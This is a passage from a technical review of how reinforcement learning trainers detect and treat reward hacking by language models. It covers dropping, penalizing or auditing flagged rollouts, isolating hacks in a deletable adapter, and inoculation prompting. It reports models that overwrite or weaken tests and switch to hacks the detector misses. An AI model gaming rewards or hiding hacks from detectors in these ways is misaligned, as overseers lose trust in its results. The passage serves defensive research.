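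The most surprising success was the probe in the medical chat task. It ranked a random hack above a random honest answer only 65 percent of the time. At its best cutoff, it caught 75 percent of hacks and wrongly flagged 48 percent of honest answers. Dropping the flagged rollouts therefore leaves the average hack with about half the weight of an honest answer, since (1 − R)/(1 − F) = 0.25/0.52. Even so, hacking fell to the level of models trained without the loophole.

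The rewards in that task help explain why. Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis earned 0.5, while a correct answer earned 1, and the experimenters had replaced the hardest questions with easier ones. These conditions already favored honest answers, so a weak detector only had to add to that incentive. In the programming task, a hack earned as much as a correct solution and most problems were hard for the model, so similar detectors had to counteract a much stronger incentive to hack.

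## How much capability does each treatment cost?

Every detector flags some honest rollouts, so each treatment loses part of what the policy could have learned from them. Updates can become noisier because fewer rollouts carry full weight. The honest solutions that get flagged may be mostly the unusual or difficult ones, so the policy learns less from those. A penalty discourages the sound steps in a flagged response along with anything wrong in it. If the detector flags every success on a prompt, the policy may learn nothing from that prompt.

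Noisier updates are usually the easiest of these problems to fix, because a trainer can sample more. If the trainer drops a random 20 percent of rollouts, generating 25 percent more restores the effective sample size. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that extra sampling helps less when rewards are wrong. Extra sampling also can't recover a kind of solution that the detector always flags.

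### When the detector flags the only success

Suppose one of eight rollouts solves a hard prompt honestly, and the detector wrongly gives it a suspicion score of 0.9. The mean-centered advantages are:

| Treatment of the success | The success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| Gradient weight 0.1, weighted baseline | +0.099 | −0.014 |
| Discount the reward to 0.1 | +0.088 | −0.013 |
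| Drop | none | 0 |
| Penalty equal to the reward | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty of twice the reward | −0.875 | +0.125 |

When only one of eight attempts succeeds, dropping it leaves seven equal rewards and no gradient, as does a penalty that exactly cancels its reward. A larger penalty is worse because it pushes the policy away from the only correct solution and toward the seven failures.

A weight of 0.1 preserves 11 percent of the original push. In standard GRPO, it preserves nearly a third if the trainer also applies the weight w when computing the standard deviation, because the effective advantage of the success is then √(7w), which is 2.65 at full weight and 0.84 at a weight of 0.1. Discounting doesn't reduce the push on this prompt in standard GRPO, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount.

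However, the same small weight also preserves some reinforcement of hacks. If the score of 0.9 is well calibrated, nine out of ten rollouts with that score are hacks, so most of the reinforcement it preserves is unwanted. The small weight is more useful when the detector overstates suspicion, because more of those rollouts are then legitimate.

### Mistakes on hard problems

Judges that check correctness reject correct answers far more often on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 2,347 mathematics problems and about 2,100 knowledge and logic questions, without seeing the right answers. They measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem, with 64 attempts each. Judges accepted correct answers more often as problems became easier, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend.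 Gupta and Joshi report that 49.0 percent of correct responses were wrongly rejected in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent in the easiest quarter.

Judges wrongly reject answers partly because they often solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and their own solution may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 39.1 percent of GPT-4o's wrong rejections on hard problems. A stronger judge may not help much. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) leveled off at about 65 percent as judges became more capable.

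These judges checked for wrong answers, not cheating. The pattern probably extends to detectors that must determine what a genuine solution would look like. A detector that searches for tampering with a test file may not have this weakness, because that search doesn't require understanding the problem. No published study appears to have measured how a hack detector's false positives vary with problem difficulty.

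If a detector did err this unevenly, its average false positive rate would greatly understate the damage on hard prompts. On a prompt that the policy solves honestly 5 percent of the time, a group of eight contains at least one success 34 percent of the time. Dropping 49 percent of honest successes at random lowers this to 19 percent, which removes nearly half of the useful groups. A uniform false positive rate of 3.5 percent would have lowered it only to 33 percent. On a prompt that the policy solves 80 percent of the time, dropping 0.6 percent of successes has almost no effect, and about 83 percent of groups still contain both a success and a failure.

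Penalties can also lower the success rate at which training settles. El Mansouri and colleagues derive how a prompt's success rate p changes from one round of GRPO to the next when rewards are noisy. With no wrong acceptances and a share ρ⁻ of right answers rejected at random, their formula becomes

p_next = 1 / [1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−J / (β√(a(1 − a))))]

Here p₀ is the reference model's success rate, J is 1 − ρ⁻, a = Jp is the acceptance rate, and β is the strength of the term that keeps the policy near the reference model. With p₀ = 0.05 and β = 1, the success rate settles at about 31 percent if every honest success keeps its reward, and at about 21 percent if a penalty cancels the reward for 49 percent of honest successes. With p₀ = 0.8 and only 0.6 percent of those rewards canceled, the success rate approaches 100 percent, as it would without the penalty.

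A policy may also learn more from unusual correct solutions than from common ones. *The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to GRPO that pushes the policy toward each accepted response in proportion to −(1 + log π), where π is the response's probability under the policy. Less likely correct responses therefore get a larger push. The bonus raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500 problems that models could solve both with and without the bonus, those trained with it also used more distinct strategies.

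This is indirect evidence that losing unusual solutions substantially reduces capability. Long responses almost always have lower probabilities than short ones, so some of the gain may come from favoring longer responses. The bonus also can't distinguish an original solution from a new hack. It would strongly reinforce any accepted response that the policy had rarely produced, which is the opposite of what a developer worried about hacking would want.

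A detector that always flags one kind of honest solution could change how the model works. Gupta and Joshi describe models that began to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Those models had another way to earn the reward, so the wrong rejections changed their style more than their ability. Gupta and Joshi also report that learning stalled when the wrong rejections covered a whole type of problem, which left the models no other way to earn the reward.

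### Blame on sound steps

In *Steering RL Training*, dropping flagged solutions led to a coding ability score 2.3 points higher than penalizing them. This may be because a penalty on a wrongly flagged solution also discourages its correct steps. For example, three of eight rollouts might solve a problem using the same key step, with the detector wrongly flagging one of the three. If the trainer keeps all three, their total advantage is +1.88. The total falls to +1.43 if the trainer drops the flagged rollout, and to +1.25 if it applies a penalty equal to the reward.

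Trainers face a similar choice with responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer. They can give these responses a negative reward or mask them (drop them from the update). *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that the developers of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, found that masking stabilized training and improved performance at a limit of 16,000 tokens. A penalty could give the model a misleading training signal by punishing sound reasoning just for being long.

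Later results depended on the length limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared masking overlong responses with penalizing them while training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages with increasing limits. At the start of the 8,000-token stage, about 30 percent of responses were too long, and masking them helped noticeably. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and had nearly vanished at 24,000. At 32,000, penalizing them gave better results, by 1.2 points on each of two AIME competitions and by 1.5 and 2.9 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The AIME differences could be chance, since the paper reports a standard deviation of about 0.7 points for such a score on AIME 2024.

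The penalty helped at the highest limit because it taught the model to be concise. Conciseness still helped when the model had 64,000 tokens at test time, with the penalized version leading by 0.3 to 3.0 points. *Part I* (2025), a study of common techniques in reinforcement learning for reasoning, similarly found that masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens but had limited benefit on long reasoning tasks. At a limit of 20,000, models trained with masking wrote longer responses than those trained without it.

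The pattern makes sense if we treat hitting the limit as a flag. At 8,000 tokens, the flag often fell on good reasoning that needed more space, so dropping those responses was safer. At 32,000, an unfinished response was more likely to have a real fault, and the penalty taught the model to avoid it. This suggests dropping suspicious rollouts when a flag is often wrong and penalizing them when it is nearly always right.

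But truncated responses differ from suspicious successes because truncation is always detectable, so the policy can't learn to evade the penalty. They also count as failures, so masking them removes discouragement, whereas dropping a suspicious success removes encouragement. Masking can still eliminate a prompt's training signal, but it does so by leaving only successes rather than only failures. If five of eight rollouts succeed and three are truncated, masking those three leaves five equal rewards and no gradient. Penalizing them would have taught the policy to finish in time.

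### Capping or masking importance weights

Another routine training problem allows a more direct comparison of partial weights with removal. Most trainers generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both load the same parameters, but small numerical differences make them assign different probabilities to the same token. If the training program gives a token probability p and the generating program gave it q, the trainer can correct for this by multiplying that token's gradient by the *importance weight* k = p/q.

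Occasionally k is so large that a few tokens dominate the update. To limit this, trainers can cap k at some maximum, such as 2, which resembles gradient weighting. They can also mask any token whose k falls outside a set range, which resembles dropping. Either rule can also apply to a whole response, using the product of its tokens' k values.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these rules on three mixture-of-experts models. Such models send each token through only some of their parameters, which makes the mismatch particularly severe. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

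| Treatment | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact weight | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Cap tokens | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Mask tokens | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Cap responses | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Mask responses | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |

Neither rule is clearly better. Masking tokens did better than capping them on two of the three models, but masking whole responses did better than capping them on only one. Most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Masking had a clearer advantage in earlier preliminary experiments in *Every Step Evolves* (2025). With the model Ring-mini-2.0, masking tokens consistently beat capping them on AIME 2025, and its final score was about 6 percent higher in relative terms.

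The choice of which tokens to cap had a much larger effect. Yu and colleagues propose a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p) for a token with probability p, which is 3.07 when p is 0.1 and 1.23 when p is 0.9. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this cap affected 3.8 percent of tokens, and accuracy reached 34.8 percent. A fixed cap of 1.13 affected a similar share, 4.3 percent, but mostly tokens that the model was unsure about. Average accuracy in those runs was 8.9 percent, below the untrained model's 28.9 percent, though the runs varied widely.

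By analogy, a detector that flags 4 percent of rollouts could reduce capability very little or a great deal, depending on which rollouts it flags. The loss would be greatest if it flagged the uncertain attempts from which the policy was learning something new.

*Sampler Replay* (2026) reports that the correction has no benefit once the model's output layer runs at higher precision, because k is then nearly always 1. The paper also tests a different weight, based on how much the two programs' computations differ in each layer of the network. Of the tokens this method removed, 80.5 percent had an importance weight of at least 1, so two plausible measures of which tokens to trust gave different results for most of the removed tokens.

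These experiments test the effect of weighting and removal on noise and bias, but not on hacking. The policy gains nothing by producing numerical differences, and a trainer can calculate k directly but can only estimate how suspicious a sample is. Masking one token also leaves the rest of the response in the update, so it is much less likely than dropping the response to lose a whole prompt.

### Damage outside the trained task

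Wrong rewards can damage abilities that the training didn't target. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues left reward noise uncorrected, Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent. This result comes from a single model, so it shows that large losses are possible, not that they are typical. A treatment can remove wrong rewards, but it can also add them by penalizing honest solutions.

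*DE-Venus* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with 10 to 90 percent of answer keys wrong, with and without Yang and colleagues' method for replacing suspect keys. When the wrong keys were answers the model was unlikely to produce, the method raised accuracy by up to 8.8 points on the trained task and 5.4 points on other tasks.

This case also gives a rough idea of how much losing prompts reduces capability. A key that no rollout matches leaves the prompt without a gradient, just as if a trainer had dropped every successful rollout on it. The gain of 8.8 points came when half of the keys were wrong, so losing about half of the prompts probably lowered performance by at least that much.

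In Yang and colleagues' experiments with 10 percent of answer keys wrong, wrong keys that the model could match lowered performance by 6.3 points more than keys it could never match. So it was much better to learn nothing from a tenth of the prompts than to learn wrong answers to them. This supports dropping suspicious samples over keeping them, though a detector might remove mostly hard prompts, which may be more useful than average.

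### The cost of leaving hacks in

A policy that relies on a hack gets almost no training on honest solutions. If it hacks on 99.9 percent of rollouts, as Phi-4-mini did in *From Rebound to Remedy*, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight contain an honest attempt. That attempt earns at most the same reward as the seven hacks in its group. If it fails, its advantage is −0.875, so training makes honest attempts less likely.

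By the end of training, Phi-4-mini solved hardly any test problems with the loophole closed. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1 to 31.2 percent when a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, supplied the reward for whole responses. They also cite a comparison in which training with judges at most 81 percent accurate left a policy worse than it started, while training with judges at least 92 percent accurate improved it.

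Damage may also not show up in single-attempt accuracy. After Zhu and Kang trained models on wrong answer keys taken from the models' own mistakes, the models solved fewer problems within several attempts than they had before training.

Wrongly rejecting honest work usually reduces capability less than this. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi summarize, 38.5 percent of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. A trainer who penalizes honest solutions makes the same kind of error. Having a small model recheck the checker's rejections during training raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points.

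In tests on Phi-4-mini, the strong discount in *From Rebound to Remedy* lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when there was no loophole and prevented a loss of 10.8 points when there was one. These figures roughly imply that treating suspicious rollouts gives higher expected accuracy if the chance that the model learns to exploit a loophole is above about 2 percent. If wrong flags instead lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, the threshold would be about 19 percent. Both estimates come from one small model and one very damaging hack, and a detector that flagged most honest solutions to hard problems could raise the threshold further.

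## When is it better to check or isolate a suspicious rollout?

Weighting, dropping and penalties all rely on a guess about whether a rollout is honest. A trainer can replace the guess with a trusted check, or limit the harm from a wrong guess by confining a suspicious rollout's updates to parameters that the trainer later deletes. Checks cost money, and deleting those parameters can also remove useful skills.

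### What the training record can't settle

Moya and colleagues prove that no adjustment to the update based only on the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. The result applies to any choice of weights, discounts or penalties when the checker's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness.

The proof compares two possible worlds. Suppose the policy writes two kinds of program, A and B, and the checker accepts both. In one world the A programs are correct and the B programs are hacks, and in the other it is the reverse. The trainer gets the same data in both worlds and, with the same random choices, makes the same update. To succeed, the update must make the hacks rarer without making the correct programs rarer. No single update can do this in both worlds, and further training doesn't help because the data stays identical.

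The proof assumes a fixed checker that never rejects a correct response. Allowing wrong rejections would only add possible worlds, so the guarantee would still be impossible. But this is a worst-case result, and a method may still work on a particular task. In a small simulation, Moya and colleagues scored the same training runs under both worlds, using gradient regularization, which favors flat regions of the reward. Success meant reducing hacks without reducing correct responses. At its strongest setting, regularization succeeded less than 25 percent of the time in the first world and never in the second. Without regularization, training always succeeded in the second world and never in the first.

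The proof doesn't apply to a detector that uses outside knowledge to rule out one of the worlds, such as the fact that overwriting a test function is cheating. In the gray zone, where that knowledge doesn't decide the case, a well-chosen weight can still improve the odds, but only new information about the rollout can settle the question.

### Turning audits into an update

The obvious way to use an audit is to push the policy away from the hacks it reveals. Because all responses share parameters, this can also make correct responses rarer. Moya and colleagues' method, *projected audit correction*, is designed to prevent that:

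1. Audit each accepted rollout with probability ρ.
2. From the audited hacks, estimate h, the direction in parameter space that makes hacks more likely. Each audited hack counts 1/ρ times, to stand in for those that nobody checked.
3. From all the rollouts, estimate g, the direction that makes acceptance more likely.
4. Remove the part of h that lies along g, which leaves v = h − (g·h/‖g‖²)g.
5. Take the ordinary GRPO step, then a further step against v.

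Since v is at right angles to g, a small step against v doesn't change the acceptance rate. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so correct responses gain whatever probability the hacks lose.

For example, suppose a policy has three responses, each with its own logit. The correct response and the hack each have probability 1/4, and the rejected response has probability 1/2. In that order, g is (1/8, 1/8, −1/4) and h is (−1/16, 3/16, −1/8). A step against h lowers the hack's logit, but raises the rejected response's logit twice as much as the correct one's. The projected direction v is (−1/8, 1/8, 0), so a step against it moves probability from the hack to the correct response and leaves the rejected response's logit unchanged.

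The correction also has to outweigh the reward's pull toward hacks. If the correction has strength λ, hacks become rarer when λ‖v‖² > g·h, which in this example means λ > 1.5. The formal guarantee requires audits to cover every hack the policy produces. In simulations with a fixed set of audited responses, hacking remained common when the set covered few of the hacks, and fell as coverage grew.

Moya and colleagues also tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where a small language model had learned to copy a misleading hint during GRPO training. The table shows results on test prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

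| Treatment | Accepted rollouts audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

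Auditing a quarter of accepted rollouts took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing them all. After five rounds of full auditing, 85.0 percent of responses were correct with the projection and 65.6 percent without it, but this gap had closed by the end. Without the projection, the method is close to an ordinary penalty on audited hacks, so most of the benefit seems to come from the audits. The task was also favorable, with a single obvious hack, perfect audits and plenty of correct responses at the start.

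### Where to spend audits

Random audits are not always enough to stop reward hacking. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the LeetCode loophole from *Steering RL Training* and started with a model that already hacked on 24 percent of rollouts. For 40 steps, they audited a third of the accepted rollouts in each batch and gave each hack they caught a large penalty. When they chose single rollouts at random, the model ended up hacking 46 to 56 percent of the time, about the same as with no audits. When they chose whole groups at random, it ended up hacking 36 to 52 percent of the time. When they audited whole groups starting with those that had the fewest accepted rollouts, hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. This method also took about half as many audits in total, because the audit budget shrank as hacks disappeared.

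The order of checks matters because GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. In a group of 16, a hack that is the only accepted rollout has an advantage of +3.75, while a hack that is one of twelve accepted rollouts has an advantage of +0.56. Auditing the first group therefore prevents much more reinforcement of hacks per rollout checked.

The size of the penalty mattered just as much. When every accepted rollout in a group is a hack, a penalty equal to the reward leaves no gradient. A penalty of twice the reward exactly reverses the original advantages, so training on the group pushes the model away from the hack. Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest accepted rollouts at each step. The hacking rate was 46 percent when they treated caught hacks as failures and 0.04 percent when they used the penalty of twice the reward.

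The audits also had to cover enough rollouts. Auditing 20 percent of accepted rollouts suppressed hacking in both runs, but auditing 10 percent left it at 40 and 45 percent. Projected audit correction uses the usual statistical remedy for a small sample, which is to scale up each correction by the inverse of the audit probability. In *Countdown-Code*, the arithmetic puzzle environment, this also stopped the hacking, but the models' solve rate on new problems was 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points lower than that of models trained with the ordered audits. A full audit, which has the same average effect as the scaled corrections, came within about two points of the ordered audits, so the loss seems to come from noise. These experiments used small models, started after hacking had emerged, and had a trusted check that was reliable and easy to run.

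Li and colleagues did not use suspicion scores to choose what to audit. Chow's rule gives a way to do so, because an audit is worth the expected harm that it prevents. If keeping a hack and punishing an honest rollout each cost 1, and dropping a rollout costs 0.2, the best action without an audit has an expected cost of

min(s, 1 − s, 0.2)

where s is the suspicion score. An audit is worth 0.05 at a score of 0.05, and 0.2 anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Audits are therefore most valuable in the gray zone, but within it the exact score doesn't matter. A better way to choose among gray-zone rollouts may be to start with prompts that have few accepted rollouts. A missed hack gets the most reinforcement there, and wrongly dropping an honest success does the most damage.

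This reasoning assumes the scores are accurate, so a hack with a score of 0.02 would never be checked. Moya and colleagues' estimate of h also depends on every accepted rollout having some chance of an audit. A trainer should therefore use part of the budget to audit random rollouts that look clean. If 2 percent of them are hacks, 150 random audits, a small number in a run of 51,200 rollouts, have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A single example may be enough to show the developer what the detector is missing. The trainer can also use these audits to recalibrate the suspicion scores.

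### Confining hacks to removable parameters

Sometimes no trusted check exists, or it costs too much to use often. The isolation method of Ward and colleagues, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to each layer, a *retain* adapter and a *forget* adapter. Each training step works like this:

1. The policy generates rollouts with both adapters on, and the detector flags some of them.
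2. The trainer computes each rollout's advantage using the mean reward of the unflagged rollouts in its group.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both adapters. Flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. With only the retain adapter on, the policy also generates some rollouts in an *anchor* environment, a similar task without the loophole. These update only the retain adapter.

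After training, the trainer deletes the forget adapter.

Flagged rollouts keep their full reward. In the earlier group of eight, each flagged hack has an advantage of +0.667 before division by the standard deviation, and pulls the forget adapter toward hacking. If the flagged hacks counted toward the mean reward, the other six advantages would sum to a negative number. Ward and colleagues found that this imbalance made the model less stable once the forget adapter was removed.

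The double-strength update makes up for the one that the retain adapter doesn't get. Without it, detected hacks would spread more slowly than undetected ones, and the detector would in effect become part of the reward. The stronger update means the policy gains nothing by evading the detector, which isn't true when flagged rollouts are dropped.

GRAFT's retain adapter learns nothing from honest rollouts that the detector wrongly flags, so a false flag does about as much harm as dropping the rollout would. Isolation's advantage over dropping comes from the hacks that the detector misses.

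### How well isolation worked

The main test used Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, where the model could hack the task by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the test's check on which numbers a solution uses, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The detector caught every hack that replaced the test with one that always passes, but none of the other two kinds. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7 percent of rollouts.

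With no treatment, the model replaced the test on most rollouts. A penalty stopped that completely, but the model learned to remove the number check instead, on about 26 percent of rollouts. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference. A developer who relied on the detector would have seen high rewards and no hacks. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test on up to 38 percent of rollouts during training, but after the forget adapter was deleted, it hacked on only 1.6 percent. Its solve rate in a version without loopholes was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. When both adapters learned from every rollout, the model still hacked on about 22 percent after one of them was deleted, so most of the improvement came from the routing.

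Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments, including the one with the undetected word "indeed". Penalties and dropping each nearly eliminated the detectable hacks but left high rates of undetectable ones. GRAFT reduced both kinds more than any other method tested. It also allowed less hacking than a penalty when the detector randomly missed half, three quarters or nine tenths of the detectable hacks. However, these runs combined isolation with a penalty. In place of a separate anchor environment, a fifth of the rollouts came from the same task with only the retain adapter on, and flagged hacks in those rollouts received a penalty.

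A third experiment used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B learned from recorded attempts at multi-step programming tasks, half of which contained hacks. The detector caught 20 percent of the hacks, so 44 percent of the unflagged attempts were hacks. Ward and colleagues then gave the trained model 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. The model trained with GRAFT never hacked, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data both hacked on about 30 percent of tasks. GRAFT and perfect filtering led to about the same number of correct solutions.

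The result is less impressive without that prompt, because most methods then led to hacking on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks. These included a version of GRAFT without routing, which solved more tasks correctly. Each method had only one training run. The detector's misses were random, so the experiment didn't test a detector that consistently misses the same kind of hack.

### Why undetected hacks might disappear too

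Undetected hacks still update the retain adapter, so it isn't obvious why deleting the forget adapter should remove them. Ward and colleagues suggest three mechanisms:

- *Preempting exploration*: a policy that already earns full reward from detected hacks has little to gain from trying other kinds.
- *Inoculation*: if the forget adapter already makes undetected hacks likely, they are less of a surprise to the model and change the retain adapter less.
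- *Absorption*: if the forget adapter already contains features related to hacking, new hacks may strengthen those features and leave the retain adapter mostly unchanged.

Preempting exploration is consistent with the Countdown-Code results, since undetectable hacks never became common during training. It can't explain the results of the supervised experiment, where the data were fixed, or of the toy environments where the policy kept producing undetectable hacks throughout. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for the other two mechanisms limited.

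Inoculation and absorption both require the detected hacks to have something in common with the missed ones. A detector may not be enough if it catches too few hacks or only unusual ones. In one toy environment, swapping the words the detector recognized with those it missed raised GRAFT's hacking rate to about 60 percent, probably because most early hacks then went undetected.

### What isolation costs

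GRAFT often led to worse performance on the intended task than a penalty did, especially in the toy environments. Honest rollouts update both adapters, so some useful learning can end up in the adapter the trainer deletes. The policy also keeps hacking during training, and if it hacks on every rollout, it has no honest successes to learn from. In a version of a sorting task designed to favor hacking, GRAFT couldn't overcome this problem, and a penalty did slightly better because it made honest attempts worthwhile.

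Without anchor rollouts, task performance fell to nearly zero in two of the six toy environments but hardly changed in Countdown-Code. A developer may have trouble finding a similar environment without loopholes. Ward and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks in which penalties fail, and used keyword and rule-based detectors with simple blind spots. Their results show that GRAFT can work where a penalty doesn't, but not how often such cases arise in practice or whether GRAFT works with a judge model.

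Isolation can also remove wanted behavior. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned three models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on harmful advice that also contained something desirable, such as historical background. They compared GRAFT with their own method, which relies on a special prompt. GRAFT left less of the harmful behavior in 11 of 12 combinations of task and model, but it preserved less of the desirable behavior on two of the three models. On one of those two, only 13 percent of answers about extreme sports included historical background after GRAFT, compared with 89 percent after the other method.

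This case was hard for GRAFT because every flagged example contained both the harmful behavior and the desirable one. The same problem could arise with a rollout that solves a task correctly but also tampers with the tests. If many flagged rollouts are like that, removing what the model learned from them may make it much less capable.

*A quick list of reward hacking interventions*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, describes another form of isolation. When the detector flags a response, the trainer asks the model to try again without misbehaving, and trains only on the second attempt. The first response gets no gradient, so training puts less pressure on the model to hide its misbehavior from the detector. The post reports no experiment testing this idea.

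### Asking for the hack during training

*Inoculation prompting* isolates a behavior using the prompt instead of the model's parameters. The trainer adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the hack, then removes it after training. The model should learn to hack when asked, and rewarding the hack no longer trains it to disobey. This doesn't require a detector during training, so the trainer doesn't have to decide how to handle ambiguous rollouts.

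Khalifa and colleagues report the most favorable result. Two models hacked on nearly 100 percent of rollouts in Countdown-Code with the instruction in place, and almost completely stopped when it was removed. But a model that hacks this often gets almost no practice at the intended task. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation prompting in the same environment reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and the model solved fewer puzzles than with GRAFT. The method matched GRAFT on both measures when only half of the prompts allowed hacks, probably because the other half still rewarded honest solutions.

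Other results are weaker. In programming experiments from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), models trained with inoculation prompting still hacked 23 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the test system prompt. Without inoculation, the rate was 49.8 percent under the system prompt used in training. The inoculated runs had a spread of 10 to 17 percentage points. Africa and Holmes also describe the protection in reinforcement learning as partial, citing the workshop paper by Wong, Engels and Nanda. They report that Anthropic used the technique in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

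Because the training instruction is ordinary English, a user can type it and bring the behavior back. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models on harmful advice with an improved form of inoculation prompting. When they typed the training instruction afterward, 12 to 32 percent of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, in the cases where the test was informative. Their alternative replaces the instruction with a new token that users can't type and that the developer removes before release. With this token, the rate was at most 8 percent. The token also worked for reward hacks in supervised training, but not for sycophancy or harassment, and they did not test it in reinforcement learning.

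## How should the treatment be chosen for a given detector?

The choice of treatment depends on how likely a rollout is to be a hack, how much harm reinforcing a hack would do, and how much the policy would lose if the trainer ignored an honest rollout. A detector helps estimate only the first, and the probability that a flagged rollout is a hack changes during a run.

### What a flag means

If a share π of rollouts are hacks, and the detector has recall R and false positive rate F, the probability that a flagged rollout is a hack is

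πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

With R = 0.9 and F = 0.05:

| Hacks among all rollouts | Hacks among flagged rollouts | Hacks among unflagged rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 89% | 4% |
| 79% | 99% | 28% |

A treatment that suits the start of a run may be wrong later, even if the detector hasn't changed, because the hacking rate can rise. Untreated models in *Steering RL Training* reached a hacking rate of 79 percent. At that rate, a rollout that the detector clears is about as likely to be a hack as a flagged one was when the rate was 2 percent.

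The trainer should calculate π among accepted rollouts, since a rejected rollout can't be a hack. If 2 percent of all rollouts are hacks and 20 percent are honest successes, hacks make up 9 percent of accepted rollouts. A flagged rollout that was accepted then has a 64 percent chance of being a hack, compared with 27 percent if π is calculated over all rollouts, provided the detector flags honest successes and honest failures equally often.

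A flag may also be weaker evidence of a hack on hard prompts. Gupta and Joshi report that correctness judges wrongly rejected 49 percent of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent on the easiest. If a hack detector had the same false positive rates, and 30 percent of accepted rollouts were hacks, a flagged rollout would have a 98 percent chance of being a hack on the easiest prompts and a 44 percent chance on the hardest.

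### Calibrating on the current policy

A trainer can calibrate suspicion scores by auditing some of the current policy's own rollouts:

1. Sample accepted rollouts from the last few steps, covering the whole range of scores, and record the chance each rollout had of being sampled.
2. Audit them.
3. Fit a curve from raw scores to hack frequencies, counting each audited rollout in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. With a few hundred audits, a curve with two parameters is usually enough: logit(p) = a + b·logit(s), where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)).
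4. Test the curve on audits that played no part in the fit.

The audits are more informative when spread over many prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight rollouts of the same prompt. If a detector's errors are as strongly correlated, auditing all eight rollouts gives about as much information as 1.7 independent audits.

Between full calibrations, the trainer can adjust a alone. When hacks become more common but still get the same scores as before, the odds behind every score rise by the same factor. For example, a score of 0.4 from a detector calibrated on equal numbers of hacks and honest rollouts means a 1.3 percent chance of a hack when hacks are 2 percent of the batch, and 22 percent when they are 30 percent. The share of flagged rollouts, f, gives an estimate of the current hack rate:

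π = (f − F)/(R − F)

If the policy switches to a hack that the detector misses, f falls and this estimate of the hack rate falls too, even though the policy is still hacking. Only audits of unflagged rollouts would show the change.

Hacks can spread quickly, so calibration has to be frequent. In all but one of the runs where Wang and colleagues observed hacking, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after it took hold. If hacks went from 2 to 30 percent of rollouts in 40 steps, their odds would double about every nine steps. At that rate, a rollout with a 20 percent chance of being a hack at the last calibration would have a 35 percent chance ten steps later. For runs of a few hundred steps, a reasonable schedule might be to update a every 10 steps and refit the curve every 50, or sooner if the flag rate jumps. No published experiment appears to have compared schedules.

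### When to keep, drop or discount

Let p be the calibrated probability that an accepted rollout is a hack. Let H be the harm from reinforcing a hack with an advantage of 1, and V the value of reinforcing an honest success with the same advantage. If harm and value are both proportional to the advantage A, the expected benefit of training on the rollout is

A × [(1 − p)V − pH]

Dropping the rollout makes this zero. Keeping it with a reward of 1 gives it a positive advantage (or none, if every other rollout also succeeded), so dropping beats keeping when the bracket is negative:

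p > V/(V + H)

Discounting the reward to 1 − p makes the advantage negative only when p > 1 − m, where m is the average reward of the other rollouts on the prompt. When the bracket is negative, the update helps only in that case. The best of the three options is then to:

- keep the rollout if p is below V/(V + H)
- drop it if p is above V/(V + H) but below 1 − m
- discount it if p is above both.

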